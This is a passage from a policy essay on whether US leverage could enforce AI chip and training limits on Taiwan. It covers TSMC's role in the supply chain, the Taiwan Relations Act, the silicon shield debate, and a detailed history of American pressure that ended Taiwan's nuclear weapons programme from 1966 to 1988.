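# Taiwan's chip dominance and the limits of American leverage over AI

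## Taiwan's chips, its tie to the United States and the question of AI limits

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the southeast coast of China. The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan but has never controlled it. The United States has helped protect the island since 1950, although it has not recognised Taiwan's government since 1979. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is based there, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the processors that American companies use to train and run artificial intelligence.

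In the 1970s and 1980s, Taiwan's need for protection gave Washington leverage over it, meaning the ability to change another state's conduct by threatening or offering something it cares about. Washington used that leverage to make Taiwan give up its work on nuclear weapons. One might argue that if governments now wanted binding limits on AI, the United States could not make Taiwan comply in the same way, because the American AI industry now depends on Taiwan and a country cannot credibly threaten a supplier it cannot replace. By the same argument, Washington might also be unable to use Taiwan's factories to hold anyone else to those limits. Few writers on Taiwan or AI have addressed this argument directly, so much of any answer has to be inferred from related cases.

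### How an AI chip comes to be

An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models. American companies that own no chip factories, such as Nvidia and AMD, usually design these chips, using specialised software that is also mostly American. They send the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC is the largest foundry. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes how this split between design and manufacturing developed over several decades, as American firms moved from manufacturing to design and Taiwanese foundries invested in better manufacturing methods.

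At the foundry, machines build the circuit in layers on a round silicon wafer, using light to print each layer's pattern. Leading-edge chips, made with the newest processes in volume production, need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it. Some of the chips on each wafer are faulty, and the share that work, called the yield, largely determines what each chip costs. High yields depend on know-how that engineers learn on the job and no manual fully records. This is one reason Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, considers Taiwan's foundries hard to replace in the short to medium term.

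A processor that trains a large model must move huge amounts of data in and out of memory, so designers put stacks of very fast memory right beside it. These stacks come chiefly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one working AI chip. In TSMC's method, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, the two sit side by side on a thin base whose fine wiring carries data between them. Christopher Cytera, a semiconductor executive writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concludes that most wafers made at TSMC's new factories in Arizona will still depend on Taiwanese processes and suppliers. That could change, since TSMC's latest investment in Arizona includes packaging plants.

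The last step is assembly, in which manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. Taiwanese firms do much of this work too. According to Sherry Hsiao's September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, AMD's Helios system relies on two Taiwanese packaging companies and on the server makers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform has 150 supply partners in Taiwan. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make its first chip, which it designed with the American firm Broadcom.

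Taiwan does not control the whole chain, however. Besides Dutch machines and American software, its factories need gallium and germanium, which come almost entirely from Chinese companies. They also need helium, and Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's supply, had stopped production because of the war in Iran, the Stimson Center reported in May 2026. Liu describes Taiwan as running the most sensitive factory stage in the system while holding few of the other chokepoints. The United States and its allies could therefore cut off Taiwan at one stage of production, just as Taiwan could cut off the United States at another.

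### Taiwan's legal position

The government in Taipei still formally calls itself the Republic of China. It ruled the mainland until 1949, when it lost a civil war to the Communists and retreated to Taiwan. The United States continued to recognise it as the government of all China for almost thirty years. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to protect Taiwan in 1950, after the Korean War broke out, and the two governments signed a mutual defence treaty in 1954. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) traces how these formal ties ended. In 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing and expelled Taipei's representatives. In December 1978 the Carter administration announced that it would recognise Beijing and break off diplomatic relations with Taipei on January 1, 1979. The defence treaty ended on January 1, 1980. Washington "acknowledges"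 Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China but has never endorsed it.

Congress feared for the island's security and in 1979 passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which still governs the relationship. The Act, set out in the United States Code's *Taiwan Relations* (2024), makes it American policy to treat any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a matter "of grave concern". It commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to "maintain the capacity" to resist force or coercion against the island, but it does not oblige the United States to fight. If a threat arises, the Act directs the President to inform Congress, and the two then decide on "appropriate action".

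This gap is the legal root of strategic ambiguity, Washington's policy of not saying publicly whether it would intervene if China attacked Taiwan, as the Brookings Institution's *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* explains. President Trump has kept to it. Asked in February 2025 whether China would never take Taiwan by force while he was president, he answered, "I never comment on that", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2025). Xi Jinping put the question to him directly at their Beijing summit in May 2026 and got much the same answer, by Trump's account in To Vima. *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (Madhani, Weissert and Mistreanu, 2026) reported that Trump told journalists on the flight home that the last thing the country needed was a war 9,500 miles away, while his secretary of state,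 Marco Rubio, called Taiwan policy "unchanged". The American ambassador in Beijing repeated Rubio's assurance after a second summit in September, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Jacques deLisle is less sure there is a policy behind the vagueness. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), he writes of an "unstrategic ambiguity" in American commitments, though he advises against reading major change into passing events.

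Three features of this arrangement matter for the question of AI limits. The United States has no treaty obligation to protect Taiwan, so it can make its protection depend on Taiwan's conduct without breaking one. Arms are harder to use as leverage, at least on paper, because the Taiwan Relations Act tells the President and Congress to decide what to supply "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". The Act also applies American laws that refer to foreign countries to Taiwan, so Taiwanese companies can still be subject to American export rules despite the lack of diplomatic relations.

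Taiwan's status also complicates any international agreement on AI, because a government outside the United Nations cannot count on a place in a treaty negotiated there. But in January 2026 Taiwan supported Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on chip supply chains, through a joint statement with the United States, and the State Department lists it as a "Non-Signatory Participant" alongside 25 signatories, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). A pact limiting AI could include Taiwan in the same way, but the commitment would then be mainly between Taiwan and the United States.

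### What AI limits could be

Here, "AI limits" means binding restrictions on AI training, AI chips or who may receive those chips. Export controls are the kind that already exists on a large scale. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also control goods made abroad with American technology, including chips that never enter the United States. TSMC's products can fall under the rule because its factories use American software and tools.

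Stricter limits would track AI chips or cap their production. Under a tracking scheme, each chip would be registered when it left the packaging line, and its owner would have to report its location and the recipient of any transfer. Under a production cap, governments would agree on how many AI chips, or how much total computing power, the world's factories could produce each year. These caps remain proposals. They would affect Taiwan more than any other place because most of the chips are made there.

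Training thresholds apply to the use of the chips. They set a line, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a developer must report a training run, take precautions or stop. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, put extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order of 2023 required reports above 10^26, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The amount of computing in a training run is roughly

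number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of training.

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second together perform 4 × 10^18. They would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and 3.5 × 10^25 operations in a hundred. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and of what type, can therefore work out the largest run it could have completed in a given time. Otherwise, the inspector has to take the company's word, so proposals for training limits tend to involve tracking chips. A foundry can help count the chips, but it cannot see how its customers' customers use them.

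No agreement of this kind is close. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), Washington and Beijing launched a dialogue on AI around the summit of September 24, 2026, but left their technology competition unresolved.

Washington could involve Taiwan in such limits in two ways, and the argument about leverage leads to a different conclusion for each. Enforcement on Taiwan means making Taiwan itself obey, for example by holding TSMC to a production quota or keeping a data centre on the island below a training threshold. American pressure over Taiwan's nuclear programme was enforcement of this kind. Enforcement through Taiwan means using its factories to make other countries obey, for example by having TSMC refuse orders from a Chinese chip designer.

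TSMC's dominance makes it harder for Washington to put pressure on Taiwan, which could respond by withholding chips that American companies need. It also helps Washington restrict a third country's access to chips if Taiwan cooperates, because TSMC's refusal to sell would cut off most of the supply. Since a worldwide production cap would restrict both Taiwan and the countries that buy its chips, TSMC's dominance would both hinder and help Washington in imposing one. The cap would also leave American companies with fewer chips, so the United States would have to want it enough to accept that shortage before trying to make Taiwan comply.

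### The silicon shield

The idea that chips have changed Taiwan's standing with the great powers is older than the AI boom. In September 2000, the journalist Craig Addison argued in the International Herald Tribune article *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* that the world's need for Taiwan's electronics protects the island. A book followed in 2001. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, and Addison was thinking of notebook computers and networking equipment as much as of chips. He named the computer makers Acer and Quanta alongside TSMC.

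Addison made two claims that later writers often treat as one, though Hsieh (2019) separates them. The first is that an attack on Taiwan would wreck supply chains and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies, so China's leaders would "have to think long and hard" before ordering it. The second is that American military action to protect the island was "highly probable", even without a formal promise, because so much of the American economy relied on a productive Taiwan. As evidence, he cited the Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with its freedom, and the two aircraft carrier groups that the United States sent in 1996 when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait. He interpreted the carriers as a warning that Washington would not let anyone disrupt the island's exports, but the article quotes no American official who gave exports as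 the reason.

Critics of the claim about Beijing say it gets China's motives wrong. The Communist Party already wanted Taiwan in 1949, decades before TSMC opened in 1987. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if Beijing concludes that peaceful unification has become impossible, and neither condition concerns industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Beijing's interest in unification does not depend on any economic benefit. It also reports that Chinese regulators have been considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. A government that meant to seize Taiwan for its factories would be unlikely to prepare its own industry to do without them.

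The usual reply is that an invasion would harm China, whatever its reasons for wanting Taiwan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and bring economic turmoil to both sides (Taipei Times, 2022). This partly answers the critics, because a government motivated by national pride can still be deterred by the damage an invasion would cause.

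But the economic damage that a war over Taiwan would do to China could shrink. The rule that Chinese regulators are weighing would reduce it, since a China that buys less from TSMC loses less when TSMC stops. American export controls also reduce it by keeping the best AI chips out of Chinese hands. Deterrence also depends on Beijing's leaders weighing the damage rationally, and an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) grants that no supply chain can guarantee that they will. Asia Times gives the Taiwanese belief in the shield "some merit" and stresses its limits, which seems about right. Chips make a war more damaging to China's economy, but nobody can show that they have prevented one, because American and Taiwanese arms were deterring an attack over the same years. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Taiwan now counts on drone swarms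 as well as chips.

Whether chips restrain Beijing matters a good deal for the chance of war, but Washington's ability to enforce limits on AI depends on Addison's other claim, that chips bind the United States to Taiwan. The AI boom has strengthened that claim. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. In a November 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in the contest with China, Voice of America reported. Lin has an obvious interest in Americans believing this. The State Department's reply was friendly but vaguer, praising the trade relationship and TSMC's investment in Arizona.

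The United States can have a strong interest in Taiwan's safety without being bound to defend it. Liu notes that the more cautious research does not find that economic interdependence automatically leads to a reliable military commitment. Addison's claim is also about whether the United States would defend Taiwan against China, whereas enforcing AI limits on Taiwan would mean putting pressure on Taiwan itself. Extending the claim to AI limits requires the further premise that a country which cannot do without Taiwan's chips has no threat left that Taiwan would believe. A threat to abandon the island to China would be the hardest to believe, because carrying it out would put at risk the factories that the United States needs. A tariff, or a hold on the American software that those factories use, would be a much smaller step.

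## How the United States stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons work

Taiwan's leaders began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons after China tested its first bomb in 1964. They feared that the United States would hesitate to fight a nuclear-armed China on their behalf, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). Over the next two decades, American officials protested, sent inspectors and got Taiwan's government to promise to stop the work, but Taiwanese engineers kept returning to it. The effort ended only in 1988, when Taiwan closed its main research reactor under American pressure and filled an unfinished plutonium plant with concrete.

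The nuclear case is the main precedent for making Taiwan obey a limit it does not want. How far it applies to AI depends partly on whether Taiwan stopped because of American threats or because of the physical controls it accepted.

### The reactor and the 1972 estimate

A country that wants a plutonium bomb needs a reactor, which turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and a chemical plant, where workers dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium. Until this second step, called reprocessing, the plutonium remains in highly radioactive fuel rods and can't be used in weapons. American officials therefore worried more about Taiwan learning to reprocess than about it owning a reactor.

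Taiwan's military first tried to buy a reactor from the German firm Siemens. William Burr (1999), in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, reconstructs these years from American diplomatic cables for the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In June 1966 a history professor with contacts in Taiwan's security services told the American embassy that President Chiang Kai-shek was driving the weapons project. The embassy later urged the State Department to block the reactor sale. The department declined because it saw no fair ground for objecting as long as Taiwan accepted safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections and record-keeping meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The deal collapsed anyway, apparently because Chiang's adviser Wu Ta-you, a physicist, convinced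 him that the military's plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the United States.

In 1969 the Nixon administration refused to sell Taiwan a reprocessing plant, but Canada sold it a 40-megawatt research reactor. The Taiwan Research Reactor began operating in April 1973 at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which the military controlled. It was the same model as the reactor Canada had supplied to India, which produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974.

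In November 1972, before the reactor had started, American intelligence analysts believed that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a nuclear device. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, published their Special National Intelligence Estimate along with later cables. The analysts calculated that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but thought Taiwan unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. They also doubted that its leaders would test or stockpile bombs, because doing so could provoke Beijing and alienate the United States, on which the island relied for its security. This forecast held up well, as Taiwan spent much of the next sixteen years working towards the ability to make a bomb but, as far as anyone has shown, never decided to make one.

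The same month, a West German diplomat disclosed that a German company was discussing a reprocessing plant with Taiwan. Taiwanese officials called the plant small, but other information indicated that it could process fifty tons of fuel a year. Late in January 1973 the American ambassador, Walter McConaughy, told Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan that going ahead with the plant could endanger Taiwan's nuclear power industry and its wider economy. American diplomats also pressed the West German government, whose Foreign Office got the company to back out. A day after the American embassy in Bonn reported this, Shen said that Taiwan had decided against buying the plant. Burr leaves open whether the German withdrawal was decisive, but the order of events suggests that Taiwan could no longer get the plant when it gave it up.

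By October 1973 Washington had learned that Taiwan was in touch with Belgian and French suppliers instead. A team of American officials and experts visited in November and warned that Taiwan was risking its nuclear cooperation with the United States. The threat was serious because Taiwan was counting on American reactors for electricity. Shen answered that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of a reprocessing plant. William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat and a member of the team, would not guarantee that this was true.

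### Chiang Ching-kuo's promises, 1976 to 1978

By the summer of 1976, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo had succeeded his father as Taiwan's real leader. American embassies in Europe were again seeing signs that Taiwan wanted to buy reprocessing equipment, and the IAEA was learning more from its visits to the island. Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, so the agency took steps to inspect all of Taiwan's nuclear sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

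In September the State Department, which by now considered its evidence conclusive, protested through Ambassador Leonard Unger and demanded an end to any reprocessing on Taiwan. Taiwan's government replied within days that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", and Chiang repeated the promise to Unger in person and then in public. Burr mentions no specific penalty behind the protest in his summaries of the cables, but Unger told Chiang that American monitoring would continue. Chiang offered to have American scientists live in Taiwan at his government's expense and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. Unger preferred periodic visits by expert teams because he thought resident Americans might imply that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors.

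Chiang's promise lasted less than four months. In early January 1977, shortly before an American inspection team arrived, the State Department learned that the nuclear institute was still in touch with a Dutch supplier of reprocessing technology. The inspectors toured the institute and told its leaders that Washington was taking a stricter view of some kinds of research. The embassy's cable reported that the leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". The Americans were particularly concerned about the production of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and about a "hot laboratory", a shielded workplace where technicians could have separated small amounts of plutonium. Unger concluded from the team's report that the institute was carrying out what looked like a government decision to acquire the means to make a nuclear explosive.

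In March someone, probably an IAEA inspector, told a member of the American team that the pond holding the reactor's used fuel had an exit port that the agency's safeguards did not cover. Inspectors check used rods while they cool in the pond, so workers could have taken rods out through the unwatched port for secret reprocessing. Inspectors had found no evidence that anyone had done so. But the port and other signs of deception at the reactor persuaded the Carter administration that it needed more than another pledge.

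Unger took the American demands to Chiang on March 28, 1977. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Unger read out his talking points and left a written copy with a formal note, and Chiang repeated his support for Carter's non-proliferation policy. The demands went beyond reprocessing. Washington wanted Taiwan to suspend the reactor, transfer all its plutonium to the United States, stop work on enriching uranium and making heavy water, and direct its nuclear research toward electricity instead of explosives. Every present and future nuclear facility would come under Taiwan's cooperation agreement with the United States. Taiwan would also have to avoid any other activity that Washington, after consultation, considered useful for a nuclear explosive. Burr (2007) writes in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that the State Department gave its embassy a draft of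 the reply it wanted from Chiang.

Chiang gave in, and Taiwan stopped the reactor, closed the hot laboratory and ended its dealings with the Dutch company. Only a few people at the institute knew that "routine maintenance" was a cover story for the shutdown. Unger reported in May that Taiwan's leaders had made an honest if reluctant effort to comply, and he wanted Washington to show some goodwill in return. Victor Cheng of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council was in Washington to discuss an American licence for Taiwan Power's first nuclear power reactor, and Unger hoped a friendly reception would strengthen the moderates in Taiwan.

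In December 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance offered to let the research reactor restart. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977), a message to the Taipei embassy, lists the conditions. Taiwan would have to ship all the reactor's used fuel to a site chosen by the United States and pay for the transport. Until then, the IAEA would measure the fuel in the pond, watch workers move it to dry storage and seal each storage place. The pond was never to hold more than about fifty used fuel elements, a quarter of what the reactor contained.

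Vance also set limits on research. Scientists could study heavy-water reactors only on paper unless there was an agreement on safeguards. They could not analyse used fuel chemically until the two governments had agreed how to tell such analysis from reprocessing. Taiwan would convert the reactor to low-enriched uranium, which would make it harder to misuse, if research showed that this was practicable. American officials would keep "unlimited access" to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

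They used that access in the summer of 1978, when another team visited the Chungshan Institute, the military's research centre, and began to suspect a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium that can sustain an explosion, which offers a way to make a bomb without plutonium. The institute's director, General Tang, had not wanted the visit, and the inspectors could not rule out similar work elsewhere. By then Washington could make a clearer threat, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter had signed that year, let the executive branch suspend nuclear exports to a government that violated IAEA safeguards or its cooperation agreement with the United States.

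Unger brought Chiang a letter from Vance in September and found him more visibly annoyed than ever before. Chiang, who had become president that year, complained that Taiwan's vulnerability allowed the Americans to treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But within a week he gave his most categorical assurance yet. He wrote that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing a nuclear device and was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water. State Department officials found the letter highly reassuring. In a briefing at about that time, they concluded that they had no evidence of a weapons programme, though some projects still needed close scrutiny.

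The embassy in Taipei was more concerned, judging in 1978 that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open", the National Security Archive noted in a 2019 release of more cables. In January 1979, just after Washington broke off diplomatic relations, the embassy reported that a senior official had called for nuclear weapons at a defence symposium. He argued, against considerable opposition, that Taiwan "need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

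### The secret plant and the shutdown of 1988

The reactor had resumed operation in 1978, and the plans to make it safer fell years behind. According to the State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion Spent Fuel Return Program*, the two sides agreed in 1977 to study converting the reactor to the new fuel. An American laboratory finished a plan in 1980, but the Taiwanese institute disparaged it and proposed a partial conversion of its own. Taiwan did not agree to a work plan in writing until June 1982. A title in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014*, a list of declassified files, suggests that officials were still writing about help with the conversion in December 1987.

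Meanwhile, Taiwan was accumulating used fuel. John Negroponte (1986) wrote in *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, a State Department memorandum from March of that year, that the reactor's operation had "continued unabated" while the two sides arranged to remove the fuel. The reactor discharged 180 rods a year, and Taiwan had about 2,000 in storage, roughly eleven years' output. If the reactor had been producing plutonium at the rate analysts estimated in 1972, those rods held enough for about twenty bombs. Negroponte considered the safeguards adequate, and much of his memorandum concerned the cost of shipping the fuel to the United States, which he estimated at around $100 million.

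By then Taiwan had gone back to weapons work, which David Albright and Andrea Stricker describe in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to get within three to six months of producing weapons. The military believed it could not hold out against a Chinese attack for longer than that. Engineers developed a bomb design with computer simulations and high-explosive tests, because Taiwan was too small for an underground nuclear test. They planned to carry the weapon in a modified fuel tank on an attack aircraft. They also began building a secret plant to separate plutonium from the research reactor's fuel.

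They did all this while Chiang's promises were still in force. Albright and Stricker partly blame the secret 1977 agreement, because some of its terms were so ambiguous that Taiwan could interpret them in its own favour. The condition on chemical analysis is an example. A laboratory that studies small samples of used fuel needs some of the same skills and equipment as one that extracts plutonium, so permission for the first can help to conceal the second.

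Washington learned of the plant from Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and the institute's deputy director, who was informing for the CIA. He wanted to keep Taiwan from going too far and perhaps starting a war with China, according to Albright and Stricker. Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, calls him a leading figure in the weapons project. In January 1988 the United States took Chang out of Taiwan. According to The Diplomat, American officials thought his information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could identify him, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments.

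The succession in Taipei also influenced the timing. Chiang was dying, and Taiwan was moving from martial law towards elections. Albright and Stricker write that the Reagan administration decided in 1987 to close the programme because it feared Hau would seize power and order the production of weapons.

After Chang's escape, American officials visited the institute and found what Burr calls a hot cell facility, where technicians could have handled used fuel behind shielding. Nobody had separated plutonium yet, but the facility broke the earlier understandings. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor, and that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, again renounce nuclear weapons research in writing. By late March Taiwan had stopped building the plutonium plant and closed the reactor, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World*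 (1988). Later, fifty trucks filled the plant with concrete, using most of the island's daily output.

In May and June, American officials were arranging to ship heavy water from Taiwan to the United States. By the end of the year they no longer had significant concerns about the programme, although removing most of the used fuel took a few more years.

According to Albright and Stricker, if Taiwan had refused, it could have lost the enriched uranium for its power reactors and the imports that its defence and civilian industries needed. It could also have isolated itself from its closest ally while still facing China. Losing the fuel had become a considerably more serious threat since the first confrontations. Taiwan had not yet started its first nuclear power station when Unger delivered his demands in 1977, but by 1988 it had six American-designed power reactors running.

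### Threats or physical controls

Scholars agree that Taiwan gave way because it depended on the United States. They disagree about how Washington turned that dependence into compliance.

Eugene Kogan (2013), in *Proliferation Among Friends*, distinguishes coercion by punishment, which threatens to hurt a state unless it complies, from coercion by denial, which makes the forbidden activity impossible. In his account, Washington repeatedly threatened to abandon Taiwan and to damage its civilian nuclear programme, but Taiwan's leaders remained determined to get the bomb. Intrusive inspections and dismantlement succeeded because they uncovered the work and stopped it. The United States offered only minor technological rewards. Kogan (2013), in *Coercing Allies*, finds the same pattern when he compares Taiwan and South Korea, which gave up their weapons plans, with Israel and Pakistan, which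 did not. Taiwan and South Korea depended more on the United States, so it could force inspections on them more easily.

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth, gives threats much more credit. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that scholars underestimate sanctions because they study the cases where sanctions were imposed and overlook the governments that the threat deterred. From the late 1970s, American law made that threat credible. Most governments that depended on American trade and protection never began a weapons programme, because they could see that it would put both at risk. The states that did pursue weapons were mainly isolated regimes with less to lose, and sanctions on them usually failed.

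In his later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller counts only three successes in 22 cases where a programme was already under way. In a collection of reviews of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann compares its argument to traffic law, where counting tickets can't show whether speeding fines work because the drivers they deter never get one.

Taiwan does not fit the main pattern, since it started a programme despite being highly vulnerable. Miller argues that its leaders began before the American laws of the 1970s and did not expect sanctions. Once the threat of sanctions became credible, they faced consequences they had not planned for and backed down.

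The documents support Kogan's account of what ended the work. Taiwan approached suppliers again after its assurances of 1973 and 1976, and its promises of 1977 and 1978 did not prevent the secret plant of the 1980s. Its retreats lasted when they left it without something it needed, such as a supplier in 1973 or a working reactor after 1988. The 1985 order fits Miller's argument particularly poorly. By then the threat of sanctions had been credible for years and Taiwan was as vulnerable to them as any country, yet the military stepped up its preparations. It may have expected to keep them hidden, in which case the threat would not have deterred it.

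But inspection has a weaker record than Kogan's conclusion suggests. American teams found a good deal in 1977 and 1978, but even with the right to visit every nuclear facility in Taiwan, they needed an informant to learn of the plutonium plant. Many earlier discoveries had also come from insiders and outsiders, including the professor in 1966, the German diplomat in 1972 and the likely IAEA source in 1977. Albright and Stricker conclude that Chang was not yet spying for the United States in the 1970s, so the United States probably had at least one other agent then. Inspectors were most effective when somebody had told them where to look, and even then the lasting result came from closing the reactor and destroying the plant.

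Taiwan's vulnerability, which Miller emphasizes, explains why it let the inspectors in. In 1978 Chiang himself blamed his country's weakness for treatment that other governments would have refused. Fear of the American reaction also seems to have limited how far Taiwan went. Wu cited it when he argued against the Siemens plan in 1967, and the intelligence analysts of 1972 expected it to keep Taiwan from testing a weapon. So threats probably helped keep Taiwan from building a bomb, while physical controls took away its means of doing so. Albright and Stricker come closest to this view, since they credit American pressure with forcing the closure but insist on verified dismantlement.

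There is less evidence for the most extreme threat, that the United States would abandon Taiwan. Kogan counts repeated threats to do so, but the warnings in Burr's summaries of the cables concern nuclear cooperation and the economy. Some of the key exchanges were still secret when Burr wrote. During the confrontations of 1977 and 1978, the United States was also preparing to end its defence treaty with Taiwan. This gave Taiwanese officials a reason to want the bomb, but also a reason to fear losing the American support that remained.

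Other governments also helped stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons work. In the reviews that Saunders and colleagues collected, Julia Macdonald and Jayita Sarkar object that Miller pays too little attention to the supply of nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their restrictions, was taking shape in the same years as the American sanctions laws, so their effects are hard to separate. In 1973, for example, Taiwan could not build a large reprocessing plant with foreign help because the German government would not allow the sale.

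Local circumstances also helped. Burr notes in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that Chiang was an autocrat who could concede in secret without much concern for public opinion, and that fear of angering Beijing may have restrained Taiwan. Even so, Burr calls the appeals to Chiang an "incomplete success". The United States risked little by pressing him. It did not buy plutonium from Taiwan, and no American industry depended on the reactor. Closing it hurt only Taiwan, so Chiang had no supply to withhold in return.

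### How inspectors still work in Taiwan

Taiwan remains under international nuclear inspection even though it cannot take part in the usual treaties. In 1970, before it lost its UN seat, the Republic of China ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Beijing has since called that ratification illegal. Taiwan says it will keep to the treaty's rules, and the United States regards it as bound by them. But the IAEA cannot treat Taiwan as an ordinary member state, so the inspections rest on a different legal basis.

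The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear programme under a three-way agreement that it signed with the Republic of China and the United States in December 1971. A White House assessment sent to Congress in January 2014 explains how it works. The agreement lets the IAEA inspect nuclear material and equipment that the United States has supplied to Taiwan, and Taiwan has agreed to treat everything nuclear on the island as if it came from the United States. This brings the whole programme under inspection. It also allows countries such as Canada and France to supply Taiwan, because their exports can be added to the inventory of American-supplied items.

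In 1998 the IAEA's deputy head for safeguards wrote to propose that Taiwan also accept the measures of the Additional Protocol, stricter rules that give inspectors more information and wider access. The chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council agreed by letter three months later, so Taiwan accepted the measures without signing the protocol as a state. It was the first place with a significant nuclear programme to accept them. By the time of the 2014 assessment, the IAEA had repeatedly concluded that all of Taiwan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

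The current US–Taiwan nuclear agreement dates from December 2013. The American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which act as unofficial embassies, signed it for the two governments. It turns much of what Unger demanded in secret in 1977 into a public legal obligation. Taiwan may not possess plants for enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel, producing heavy water or making fuel that contains plutonium, though the agreement does not ban the United States from having them. Taiwan also may not use anything covered by the agreement for explosives or any other military purpose. New nuclear material and equipment may enter the island only with the written consent of both sides. In return, the United States agrees to try to ensure a reliable supply of reactor fuel.

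If the IAEA stops its inspections, the agreement requires the two sides to arrange an equivalent system immediately. Until that system is in place, the United States may send its own inspectors to check Taiwan's nuclear material and install monitoring devices. If Taiwan seriously breaks the rules or sets off a nuclear device, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied, though it must pay fair market value. Either side can terminate the agreement on a year's notice, but the bans and inspections would continue for as long as any material or equipment they cover remained usable on the island.

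## When dependence gives one state leverage over another

When American officials pressed Taiwan over plutonium, they put at risk nothing that the United States needed. The argument that chips have changed this has four premises:

1. The United States had leverage in the nuclear case because the dependence was one-sided. Taiwan needed American protection and reactor fuel, while the United States needed little from Taiwan.
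2. The United States now depends on Taiwan's chips and cannot replace them quickly.
3. A threat is not credible if carrying it out would cost the threatener more than the other side's compliance is worth.
4. The means of enforcing AI limits on Taiwan would interrupt the supply of chips.

If all four premises are true, American leverage over Taiwan on AI is limited. The first two concern who needs whom, which matters only if one country's need gives another power over it. Scholars have argued since the 1940s about whether it does.

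### How trade becomes a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in a 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Other economists ignored it for decades, but Eichengreen (2026) credits it with founding geoeconomics, the study of how states use trade and finance for strategic ends.

Hirschman started from the fact that every government can stop trade from crossing its borders. If country B gains from trading with country A, A's government can take that gain away, so the more B gains, the more A can hurt it. Hirschman called this power the influence effect, and a government gets the most from it by arranging its trade so that a break would hurt its partners more than itself. Nazi Germany, for example, bought heavily from its poorer neighbours in eastern Europe during the 1930s, often at prices above the world level. Hirschman thought that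 ordinary trade between a large country and a small one could create the same power without generous prices or even a deliberate plan.

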